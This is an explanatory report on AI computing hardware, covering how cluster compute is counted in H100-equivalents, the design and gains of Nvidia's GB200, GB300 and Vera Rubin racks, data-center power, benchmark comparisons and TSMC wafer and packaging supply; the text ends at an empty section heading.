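# AI Computing Hardware: Supply, Nvidia GB200 and GB300 Deployment, and the Growth of Training Compute

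## What an AI cluster is and how its computing power is counted

An AI cluster is a group of computers connected by fast networks so that they can work almost as a single machine to train or run large AI models. The calculations run on AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors designed to do many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. The largest AI projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips. Training creates a model by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, over weeks of calculation, and it needs many chips that can exchange results constantly. Inference runs the finished model for users. The chips must read the parameters from memory repeatedly to produce an answer, so memory speed often matters as much as arithmetic speed.

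### From die to data center

The smallest part of an AI cluster is the logic die, a rectangle of silicon that does the calculating. The die in Nvidia's H100, the chip that dominated AI in 2023 and 2024, measures 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors, according to Nvidia (2022). Five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and feed it data. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the packaged chip by joining the die and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process it calls CoWoS. Nvidia calls its packaged chips GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. In the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, each GPU contains two dies. A link between them carries 10 terabytes per second, so software can treat the pair as one processor.

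A GB200 "superchip" is a board with two B200 GPUs and one Grace CPU, a general-purpose processor. Each tray holds two of these boards, and a rack holds eighteen of these trays. Nvidia sells the full liquid-cooled rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as the GB200 NVL72. The GB300 NVL72 has the same layout but uses a later chip, the B300, also called Blackwell Ultra.

An AI cluster is a group of racks connected by a shared scale-out network, either InfiniBand or Ethernet. Within each rack, a faster scale-up network connects the GPUs. Nvidia's scale-up network, NVLink, gives each GPU 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. For the scale-out network, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, lists one 400-gigabit-per-second network card per GPU in the GB200 rack. This gives each GPU 50 gigabytes per second, one-eighteenth of its NVLink speed.

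A data center is a physical site and is not necessarily a single cluster. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI hardware, defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that run specialized AI hardware and share a hardware owner or facility operator. As a rule of thumb, it counts buildings as nearby if they are less than 10 km apart. The buildings may or may not share a network.

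Counts of "chips" are often wrong because one GB200 superchip contains two GPUs, each with two dies. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put Blackwell shipments at 6 million GPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales estimates points out that he was counting dies, so the figure means 3 million packaged GPUs. The name GB200 is also used ambiguously. Strictly, 50,000 GB200s would contain 100,000 GPUs, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database warns that people in the industry who speak of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

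### Operations, number formats and headline ratings

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. An amount of computing work is counted in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does per second. Vendors write the speed as "FLOPS", which is easy to confuse with the amount of work. Modern AI chips reach petaFLOP/s speeds, where one petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second.

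A chip runs faster when it uses fewer bits for each number. A 16-bit format can represent 65,536 patterns, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format only 16. Fewer bits make the numbers coarser, but they also allow smaller circuits and leave less data to move. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Designers have found ways to make the coarse formats usable. The H100 has two 8-bit formats. One uses four bits for the exponent, which sets the range, and three for the digits, while the other moves one bit from the digits to the exponent for more range. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 16 values, which brings the total to about 4.5 bits per value. Nvidia therefore puts the memory saving over 8-bit numbers at about 1.8 times rather than 2.

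It also matters whether a rating is dense or sparse. A dense rating counts every multiplication. A sparse rating can be up to twice as high because it applies when half the parameters are zero, in a regular pattern that lets the hardware skip them. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 teraFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, with an asterisk. In a copy of the datasheet hosted by Cisco, Nvidia explains that the ratings marked this way are with sparsity and are half as high without it. The dense rating is therefore 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. This is the rating to use for most frontier training runs, which, to the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, use 8-bit numbers without sparsity.

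The GB200 rack shows how far a headline can drift from the speed that matters for training. These are Nvidia's ratings, with the sparse ones halved where it gives no dense figure:

| Number format | Rack, sparse (petaFLOP/s) | Rack, dense (petaFLOP/s) | One GPU, dense (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1,440 | 720 | 10 |
| 8-bit | 720 | 360 | 5 |
| 16-bit | 360 | 180 | 2.5 |

Nvidia markets this rack as an "exascale computer", meaning one that performs at least 1,000 petaFLOP/s, but only its sparse 4-bit rating is that high. Its peak for training is a quarter of that rating in dense 8-bit arithmetic and an eighth in 16-bit. Real workloads achieve only a share of these peaks, called their utilization.

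Figures from different sources may also not be comparable, because some measure computing speed at different precisions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measured clusters by 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI's current databases use 8-bit speed, which is twice as high for the same Blackwell cluster.

### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Computing power is instead usually counted in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines this figure as a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100, multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so a million TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100e.

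For a GPU in a GB200 rack the sum runs:

5 × 10^15 ÷ 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 H100e

Both inputs match the figures on Nvidia's own pages. The superchip is listed at 20 petaFLOP/s, which falls to 10 when corrected for sparsity, or 5 for each of its two GPUs. A 72-GPU rack therefore comes to about 180 H100e, or 2.5 per GPU. A B200 sold outside these systems is rated about 10% lower, so it counts as roughly 2.3 H100e.

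The H100e is based on a single figure from a chip's specification sheet, its arithmetic speed, so it leaves out a lot, most obviously memory. The H200 has the same arithmetic rating as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and both count as exactly one H100e. The GB300 rack has the same 8-bit rating as the GB200 rack, so both count as about 180 H100e, although Nvidia lists the GB300 rack with 50% more dense 4-bit speed (1,080 petaFLOP/s against 720) and 20 terabytes of GPU memory against 13.4.

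Counting in H100e also leaves out the links between GPUs. Nvidia projects that GB200 racks will train a 1.8-trillion-parameter model four times as fast as H100 servers, with about 32,800 GPUs on each side. Based on H100e, they should be only 2.5 times as fast. This is a vendor's projection and deserves some skepticism, but faster links between GPUs are a likely reason for much of the difference.

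The gap is wider for inference. On 18 November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks using tools, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times. Nvidia claims that, on the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, a GB300 rack can serve up to 20 times as many AI coding agents at once per megawatt as the older H200. The two chips' rated performance per watt of maximum power differs by only about 25%. Nvidia's figure is for a favourable case and doesn't represent a whole fleet, but its direction agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. H100e totals are a reasonable rough guide to training capacity, but they probably understate how much more inference the newer racks can do.

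### Made, shipped, installed, in use

A chip counts as made when it leaves packaging, and as shipped when the supplier delivers it, alone or in a server. It counts as installed when it is in a data center with power, cooling and network connections, and as in use when it is running a workload. Months can separate these stages, so in a fast-growing market the numbers of chips made, shipped, installed and in use differ considerably on any given date.

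Most published totals count shipments, because sales appear in company accounts. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, which may not yet be online, and it does not subtract old chips that owners have retired. For most of its estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. Even careful writers sometimes confuse shipped chips with chips in use. Epoch AI's own overview puts Nvidia's share of AI computing capacity "in use" in late 2025 at over 66%, based on this same shipment data.

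When Epoch AI has to guess which chips a new data center holds, it assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and deployment. This is a modelling convenience, and the wait can be longer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he had chips but lacked the "warm shells", buildings with power ready, to plug them into (TechRadar, *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*). Similar reports about Amazon came out in October 2026. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) said the company was allegedly taking in billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks each month while some sites had no electricity for them. Sunil (2026), in *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*, put the idle stock at $5 billion. If that stock consisted of GB300 racks at $3 million to $4 million each, it would contain about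 90,000 to 120,000 GPUs that had been shipped but not installed.

The computing power an AI company uses can differ from what it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own fleets of chips that their AI labs share with the rest of the business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately from ownership. It puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

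### IT power and facility power

Companies often give the size of a data center in megawatts or gigawatts, but these figures can refer to different quantities. IT power covers the AI chips, the rest of the servers, and the switches and management machines around them. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

Epoch AI calculates that, in GB200 systems at peak load, the servers draw 1.53 times as much power as their GPUs alone, all the IT equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole site draws 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. The site therefore draws 2.44 times as much as the GPUs. A Blackwell GPU with a maximum of 1,200 watts accounts for about 2,100 watts of IT power and 2,900 watts of facility power. A gigawatt of IT power would support about 480,000 such GPUs, or 1.2 million H100e, while a gigawatt of facility power would support about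 340,000, or 860,000 H100e. An announcement of "a gigawatt" could mean either number if it doesn't specify IT or facility power.

The last of the three ratios is peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. It varies by site, and Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. The PUE that companies publish tends to be lower because it is an average over time, and cooling uses the most power on hot days. In late November 2026, Epoch AI counted 15.1 gigawatts of IT capacity and 19.6 gigawatts of facility capacity at the 96 sites it covers. It estimated that such sites consume 60–80% of their capacity on average.

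Power also does not convert to computing at a fixed rate, because chips differ in efficiency. Of the sites in that database, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most IT power, at 1,037 megawatts, and an estimated 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, had less power but more computing, at 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100e. Either could be called the largest AI data center in the world, depending on whether size is measured by power or by computing.

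### Who does what

The supply chain behind these machines begins with the designers, chiefly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Broadcom handles the physical design of Google's TPUs and places the manufacturing orders. TSMC fabricates the logic dies for nearly all of these designers, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI names SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the main makers of HBM, which they send to TSMC for packaging. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the finished chips into servers. Developers such as Crusoe build data centers to house the servers, and hyperscalers build their own. The hyperscalers and the neoclouds, newer firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, then supply computing power to the labs that train and run the models.

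## How a GB200 or GB300 rack works and what each generation adds

In the H100 generation, AI clusters were usually built from servers with eight GPUs each. With the GB200, the basic unit became a whole rack, and software can treat its 72 GPUs almost as one very large GPU. Much of the newer systems' advantage therefore comes from the connections between chips, which makes it harder to say how much better each generation is.

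### Inside the rack

A GB200 or GB300 NVL72 has 18 compute trays, which hold the GPUs and CPUs, and nine switch trays, which connect the GPUs. Sun, who publishes hardware notes on a personal page, reports that each GB300 compute tray also has four network cards, which carry traffic to other racks, and a BlueField-3, a processor that takes over networking and storage tasks from the CPUs.

The rack has nine switch trays, each with two NVLink switch chips, for a total of 18. Each GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to every switch chip, so data can travel between any two GPUs through a single switch. Each GPU can send and receive a combined 1.8 terabytes per second over NVLink. For all 72 GPUs, that comes to about 130 terabytes per second, the figure Nvidia lists for the whole rack, which also counts both directions.

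Copper cables in cartridges at the back of the rack carry this traffic. A technician slides a tray in from the front, and its connectors plug into the cartridge. Lockwood (2026) writes in *GTC 2026 recap*, notes on Nvidia's annual conference, that loading a tray too hastily can bend a connector pin, and that the whole rack must then come out of service for repair.

So many GPUs in one rack give off more heat than fans can easily remove, so coolant flows through cold plates, hollow metal blocks that sit on the chips. Liquid does about 85% of the cooling in GB200 and GB300 compute trays and air does the rest, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study of the next generation. When the GB200 arrived, many data centers could not handle more than 100 kilowatts in a single rack, so Nvidia also offered a less dense version, the NVL36x2.

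Vera Rubin (VR200), which has been shipping since the second half of 2026, keeps the same basic layout with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia doubled the switch chips in each switch tray to four, cooled the compute trays entirely with liquid and removed the cables inside them, which cuts a tray's assembly time from about two hours to five minutes. It also supplies 50 volts directly to the boards that hold the GPUs, whereas in the older racks a separate board first converts the 50 volts to 12. A Vera Rubin board with two GPUs and a CPU draws about 4,800 watts, which takes 96 amps at 50 volts but would take 400 at 12. Losses grow with the square of the current, so they are about 17 times lower at the higher voltage.

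### Why 72 linked GPUs do more than nine groups of eight

The large scale-up network helps most with mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The 1.8-trillion-parameter model in Nvidia's GB200 projections, for example, fills 1.8 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the model needs at least three of them.

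When an operator spreads the experts evenly over 72 GPUs, the GPUs must send each token's data to its chosen experts at every layer and then collect the results. In an NVL72, all of these transfers stay inside the rack and use NVLink. If the GPUs instead sit in nine servers of eight, about eight in nine transfers cross the scale-out network between servers, which is far slower. Even in a GB200 system, a GPU's network card has one-eighteenth the speed of its NVLink connections.

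The operator could reduce the traffic by using fewer GPUs, but each GPU would then have more parameters to read. When many people use the model at once, nearly every expert receives some tokens, so each GPU has to read its whole share of the parameters from memory at every step. With 24 GB200 GPUs, each share is 75 gigabytes, which takes 9.4 milliseconds to read at 8 terabytes per second. With 72, it is 25 gigabytes and takes 3.1 milliseconds. A step normally produces one token per user, so each user could receive at most about 107 tokens per second with 24 GPUs, or 320 with 72, even if sending data over the links took no time.

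In the hardware notes to its InferenceX benchmark, SemiAnalysis credits this one-switch network for the GB200's dominance in serving large mixture-of-experts models. Other workloads gain less. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), cites interviews with industry experts who said that dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and small mixture-of-experts models lose little or nothing on eight-GPU servers. IFP adds that most training runs do not need such a large NVLink network either.

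### The specifications compared

The table gives dense speeds in petaFLOP/s per GPU. Link speeds count both directions, as Nvidia's do.

| | H100 | H200 | GB200 | GB300 | VR200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 4 nm | 4 nm | 4 nm | 4 nm | 3 nm |
| 16-bit speed | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8-bit speed | 1.98 | 1.98 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit speed | none | none | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 141 | 186 | 288 | 288 |
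| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.4 | 4.8 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |
| NVLink speed (TB/s) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3 |
| GPUs on one NVLink network | 8 | 8 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Rack power (kW) | – | – | about 130 | about 150 | about 225 |

Most of these are Nvidia's own ratings. The process nodes come from IFP and from Chu and colleagues, and the memory bandwidths of the H100 and H200 follow from IFP's figures.

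Two of the VR200 figures are lower than those Nvidia gave when it launched the platform in January 2026. Nvidia then promised up to 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 3.6 of NVLink bandwidth, but its product page now lists 19.2 and 3. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues reported that memory makers were struggling to meet Nvidia's target, which it had raised from the 13 terabytes per second advertised in 2025. They expected early shipments to be closer to 20. vLLM (2026), a post the inference software's developers wrote with Nvidia, also uses the lower figures, giving Rubin 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the GB200 and 1.7 times the NVLink speed. But the summary of a November blog post by Nvidia (2026) still gives 3.6 for NVLink, so the link speed is less certain.

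Nvidia also advertises 50 petaFLOP/s of 4-bit inference for Rubin and uses this number to claim five times the GB200's speed. The chip detects and skips zeros as data arrives, so it approaches 50 petaFLOP/s only when the data contains many zeros; its dense rating is 35. Chu and colleagues expect this feature to be used more than Nvidia's older form of sparsity, but they say many engineers doubt that it will work well.

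The rack power figures for the GB300 and VR200 come from TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026). For the GB200, multiplying the power of 72 GPUs at 1,200 watts each by Epoch AI's ratio of 1.53 watts of server power per watt of GPU power gives 132 kilowatts. At 1,400 watts per GPU, the top of the range that Chu and colleagues give for Blackwell, the same calculation gives 154 kilowatts, close to TrendForce's figure for the GB300. Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, came mainly in eight-GPU servers. An H200 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts by IFP's figures, so nine of them, with 72 GPUs in total, would need up to about 92 kilowatts.

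The sources differ more for Vera Rubin. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which leaves 2,500 watts for each, or 180 kilowatts per rack. At TrendForce's 225 kilowatts per rack, the same site could hold only 32,000, even with nothing set aside for cooling. Nvidia probably assumes a lower power setting. A Rubin GPU can run at up to 2,300 watts, but its default is 1,800. According to Chu and colleagues, the higher setting raises the rack's power by 20% and its performance by much less.

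### What the GB300 changes

The GB300 is a GB200 rack with a chip that Nvidia adjusted for inference. It has about 50% more memory and 50% more 4-bit speed, and Nvidia says it runs attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, twice as fast. Memory bandwidth, NVLink speed and the 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point ratings stayed the same. The rack's rating for 8-bit whole numbers fell from 720 quadrillion operations per second to 24, and its rating for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use, fell from 2,880 teraFLOP/s to 100. Nvidia probably used the freed chip space for the faster 4-bit and attention circuits.

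A lab that trains in 8-bit numbers therefore gets no more peak arithmetic from a GB300 than from a GB200. Training may still be somewhat faster on the GB300, because its larger memory reduces the need to split up the model and each GPU's connection to other racks is twice as fast, at 800 gigabits per second. Each GPU also connects directly to its network card, while in the GB200 the data passes through the Grace CPU. Nvidia returned to the route through the CPU for Vera Rubin. The GB300's extra 4-bit speed would matter if labs trained in 4-bit arithmetic, but as of December 2025 IFP had found no frontier lab whose training used it.

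Inference has two stages, and the GB300 helps each in a different way. In prefill, the model reads the user's prompt. Arithmetic speed is usually the limit here, so the GB300's faster 4-bit units help if the model can use them. In decode, the model writes the answer token by token. Memory bandwidth is usually the limit here, and it is the same as in the GB200, but the GB300 has more memory capacity. With the 1.8-trillion-parameter model spread over 72 GPUs at 8 bits, each GB200 GPU has about 161 gigabytes left for the stored context of users' conversations. Nvidia's total of 20 terabytes per GB300 rack works out to 278 usable gigabytes per GPU, which leaves 253 gigabytes for context, or 57% more. The extra memory lets the rack serve more users at once or handle longer conversations, but it doesn't necessarily make a single user's answer arrive faster.

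### NVL72 or NVL144

The Vera Rubin rack has had two names. At Nvidia's conference in March 2025, Jensen Huang began counting each die as a GPU. The rack has 72 packages with two dies each, so it became the "NVL144". Nvidia returned to counting packages in late December 2025, according to Chu and colleagues, and confirmed the name VR NVL72 at the CES trade show in January 2026. Lockwood noticed that Nvidia used the old name again at the 2026 conference without comment.

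A 2025 forecast of "NVL144" racks and a 2026 forecast of "VR NVL72" racks describe the same machine despite the halved number, and it has as many packages as a GB200 rack. The new way of counting also makes it harder to compare plans for Rubin Ultra, the version due in 2027. Lockwood thought its rack looked half as dense as the one Nvidia had announced a year earlier but could not tell from the new count exactly how much it had shrunk.

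### Where the gains come from

The ratios below compare single GPUs, except for the last row.

| | H100 to GB200 | GB200 to GB300 | GB300 to VR200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the main dies | about 2x | 1x | about 1x |
| Transistors per unit of area | about 1.3x | 1x | about 1.6x |
| 16-bit speed | 2.5x | 1x | 1.6x |
| 8-bit speed | 2.5x | 1x | 3.5x |
| Speed in the lowest precision | 5x | 1.5x | 2.3x |
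| Memory size | 2.3x | 1.5x | 1x |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4x | 1x | 2.4x |
| NVLink speed | 2x | 1x | 1.7x |
| GPUs on one NVLink network | 9x | 1x | 1x |

Blackwell uses the same class of manufacturing process as Hopper, so its main gain came from more silicon. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on one die, while Blackwell has 208 billion on two, according to Nvidia. The H100's die was already close to the largest that lithography machines can print, so each Blackwell die is probably about the same size. In that case, the area doubled and the density rose by about 30%, giving 2.6 times as many transistors. Speed at 8 bits is 2.5 times as high, so each transistor does about as much 8-bit work as before. The rest of the fivefold headline gain comes from using 4-bit numbers.

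Rubin relies on density and on specialization. TSMC's 3-nanometre process fits 336 billion transistors into a package that still has two main dies of about the maximum size, with some of the input and output circuits moved to smaller pieces of silicon beside them. Chu and colleagues break down the rise in speed. The number of processing cores went from 160 to 224, the matrix units in each core became twice as wide, and the clock sped up by 25%:

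1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5

Nvidia doubled the width only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as the GB300, and its rack draws 1.5 times as much power by TrendForce's figures. Rubin's peak speed per watt is therefore about 2.3 times the GB300's in 8-bit arithmetic, but only 7% higher in 16-bit. A lab that still does much of its training in 16-bit numbers has much less reason to upgrade.

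### Blackwell against Hopper for the same money

IFP compared the two generations by what a buyer gets per dollar. For training, it started from a cluster of B300s and estimated the cost of matching its 8-bit speed with H200s, both in eight-GPU servers. A B300 server does 36 petaFLOP/s and an H200 server 16, so the buyer needs 2.25 times as many. An H200 server costs about 55% as much, judging by median cloud rental prices, and draws 68% as much power. IFP assumes that servers make up 71% of the cost of the B300 cluster, networking 19% and energy 10%. If the B300 cluster costs 100, these inputs give for the H200 cluster:

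Servers: 71 × 2.25 × 0.548 ≈ 87.5

Networking: 19 × 2.25 ≈ 42.8

Energy: 10 × 2.25 × 0.675 ≈ 15.2

The total is about 145, close to IFP's estimate of 50% extra, which also allows for the extra switch layers in a larger cluster. The H200 servers alone cost only 23% more than the B300 servers they replace. Most of Blackwell's advantage comes from needing fewer machines, and so less networking and energy. The result depends on rental prices from late 2025 and on labs training in 8-bit numbers. If labs learned to train entirely in 4-bit numbers, the B300's peak speed would triple, while the H200's would not change.

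For inference, Nvidia claims that the GB200 is 30 times as fast as Hopper. The claim is for a trillion-parameter model that sends each user 20 tokens per second, with the Hopper servers connected by InfiniBand. IFP divides the 30 by three factors. It takes out a factor of 2 because Nvidia ran Blackwell in 4-bit numbers and Hopper in 8-bit ones, a factor of 3.5 for the slow links between Hopper servers, and a factor of 2.5 for price:

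30 ÷ (2 × 3.5 × 2.5) ≈ 1.7

At lower response speeds, IFP raises the networking factor to 6, and the advantage disappears. This is consistent with the memory ratings, since an H200 server and a B300 server offer almost the same memory bandwidth per dollar of rent.

Two of these factors are questionable. IFP removes the networking penalty because Hopper chips can work in NVLink networks of up to 256 GPUs, but it concedes that Nvidia no longer seems to sell such a system. The price factor of 2.5 also looks high, since renting a B200 server costs only 1.6 times as much as renting an H200 server in IFP's data. Using 1.6 changes the result to 2.7, although GPUs in GB200 racks may cost more than those in ordinary servers. IFP was also arguing against selling H200s to China, and its argument is stronger if the H200 is nearly as good as Blackwell. IFP's experts estimated that Blackwell has an advantage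 of 2.5 to 5 times per dollar over the Hopper servers actually on sale when running large mixture-of-experts models, and this estimate is probably the better guide for companies serving the largest models.

Nvidia's larger claim, that the GB300 gives a 50-fold increase in "AI factory output" over Hopper, needs even more care because it is the product of two projected gains, a tenfold increase in tokens per second for each user and a fivefold increase in tokens per second per megawatt. By these projections, an operator would get five times as many tokens from the same electricity, not 50 times. The fivefold gain also compares 4-bit numbers on the GB300 with 8-bit numbers on the H100.

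### Rubin against Blackwell in benchmarks

The best recent measurements compare Rubin with Blackwell and come from MLPerf Training, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a given accuracy. Vendors tune and submit their own runs. Nvidia reports that in the November 2026 round, 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300 GPUs took 8.03 minutes. On the other six tests, with 64 to 128 GPUs, Rubin was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast per GPU. DeepSeek-V3 may have gained most because it depends more on Rubin's faster links.

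These results are well short of the 3.5-fold rise in rated 8-bit speed and closer to the gains in 16-bit speed and NVLink. They also match a prediction that chuanli11 (2026) made in January 2026 in a personal blog post, *Vera Rubin NVL72*, that Rubin would run most workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the GB300 without special tuning. Nvidia's projection that Rubin can train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 is for a model of 10 trillion parameters, which is much larger than any in this round. Software will probably narrow the gap, since Nvidia has already reported faster, unverified reruns of three of the tests.

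The gap also affects the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is based on peak 8-bit speed. A Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100e and a GB300 GPU as 2.5. If Rubin trains models only 1.4 to 2 times as fast, totals in H100e will overstate how much training capacity it adds. If the racks draw as much power as TrendForce estimates, Rubin trains hardly any faster per watt on most of these tests.

Inference results vary much more. In August 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported Nvidia's own measurement that Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on agentic coding. Three months later, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported a gain between generations of over 10 times per watt on MLPerf Endpoints, a new inference benchmark. vLLM found that Rubin had 7.8 times the GB200's throughput per GPU on AgentX, a test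 of AI agents, with both systems answering at the same speed. In MLPerf, it found up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput on a model that handles images and text. Adjusted for rack power, the two vLLM gains are about 4.6 and 2.5 times per watt.

Per watt, Rubin's ratings for 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic and memory bandwidth are only about 1.6 to 2.3 times the GB300's. A 30-fold gain must therefore depend heavily on software or on test conditions, most likely a response speed that the older rack can barely reach. An operator with a mixed workload should expect a gain much closer to vLLM's figures.

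## Logic wafers and advanced packaging

A Blackwell or Rubin GPU starts as part of a 300-millimetre silicon wafer and is ready to ship about half a year later. TSMC does most of the work in between. The supply of AI chips depends on how many leading-edge wafers TSMC can process and how many of the resulting dies it can package with memory.

### From wafer to finished chip

TSMC builds a chip's circuits in layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film (lithography), and then etches away or adds material where the pattern allows. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light from ASML's machines. Lithography machines expose a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres (Patel, Xie and Wong, *AI Capacity Constraints*, 2023), and the H100's 814-square-millimetre die fills 95% of it. Processing a leading-edge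 wafer generally takes three months or more.

TSMC then tests the dies and cuts the wafer apart, which Epoch AI estimates takes one to four weeks. CoWoS packaging, final assembly and final testing take about eight more weeks. In CoWoS, TSMC mounts the working dies and the HBM stacks side by side on the wiring layer, called an interposer, and attaches that to a larger base that plugs into the circuit board. The H100's interposer is a single sheet of silicon about 0.1 millimetres thick, and larger sheets can crack. Blackwell therefore uses a version called CoWoS-L, which embeds small silicon bridges in a layer of organic material. Its yields were low until a design change in late 2024. Packaging failures are expensive because they waste the good dies and memory already in the package.

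Wafer output can run months ahead of chip output because wafers sometimes wait between production steps. In 2023, Nvidia ordered more H100 wafers than TSMC could package, so TSMC stored them almost finished in what the industry calls a die bank.

### What one wafer yields

The outer 3 millimetres of a wafer are unusable, which leaves a diameter *d* of 294 millimetres. For a die of area *S*, a standard approximation is:

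dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² ÷ 4*S* − π*d* ÷ √(2*S*)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A die the size of the H100's gives 83 − 23 = 60. Epoch AI puts typical yields on leading-edge processes at 50–85%, with large dies doing worse. At 70%, 42 of the 60 dies work. A Blackwell GPU needs two dies of about this size, so if 90% of packages also survive, one wafer produces:

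60 × 0.70 ÷ 2 × 0.90 ≈ 19 GPUs

Across Epoch AI's range of die yields, a wafer produces enough dies for about 14 to 23 GPUs. At 19 per wafer, the GPUs in an NVL72 rack take about four wafers, and the 480,000 Blackwell GPUs that a gigawatt of IT power supports take about 25,000. That gigawatt would need less than 1% of the world's 2025 supply of leading-edge wafers, which totals 3.8 million in Epoch AI's quarterly estimates.

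A packaging wafer supplies fewer GPUs than a logic wafer. Blackwell's two dies and eight HBM stacks, with each stack 11 millimetres square, cover about 2,600 square millimetres, and the same formula gives only 13 packages per wafer. For an H100, with one die and six positions for memory, it gives 27, so each Blackwell GPU needs roughly twice as much packaging capacity. In October 2026 TSMC said it was producing packages five times as large as the lithography field and developing versions 9 and 14 times as large. Even with no waste, a wafer would hold only five packages of the largest size. This is one reason TSMC is also developing CoPoS, which builds packages on panels and should cost less.

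### How Epoch AI estimates bottlenecks

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM went to the US chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It starts with estimated quarterly chip sales and adds chips that the companies had made but not sold, including about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025. It then uses die sizes, yields and memory sizes to estimate the components used in those chips.

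Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold and starts packaging about eight weeks before the sale. It therefore assigns 77% of a quarter's logic demand, and two-thirds of its packaging and memory demand, to the previous quarter. It then divides demand by supply.

TSMC does not publish wafer counts by process or packaging capacity, so Epoch AI estimates supply too. For wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an assumed price. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and dividing by TSMC's assumed 90% share of the market gives a world total of about 445,000. For CoWoS packaging, Epoch AI takes analysts' estimates of monthly capacity at the end of each year and draws a straight line between them.

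The wafer counts are probably about right. SemiAnalysis's separate estimates for 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 are about 12% lower in the first quarter and 4–10% lower in the other three. The packaging figures are less certain because capacity may not have grown linearly and the package sizes are estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's packaging used 187,000 wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's 192,000. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 for Google's chips, while JP Morgan estimates 96,000 for Broadcom, which may include chips for other customers. Annual shares are more reliable than quarterly ones, which can change a lot if the assumed lags are wrong by a few weeks.

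### Packaging ran out first

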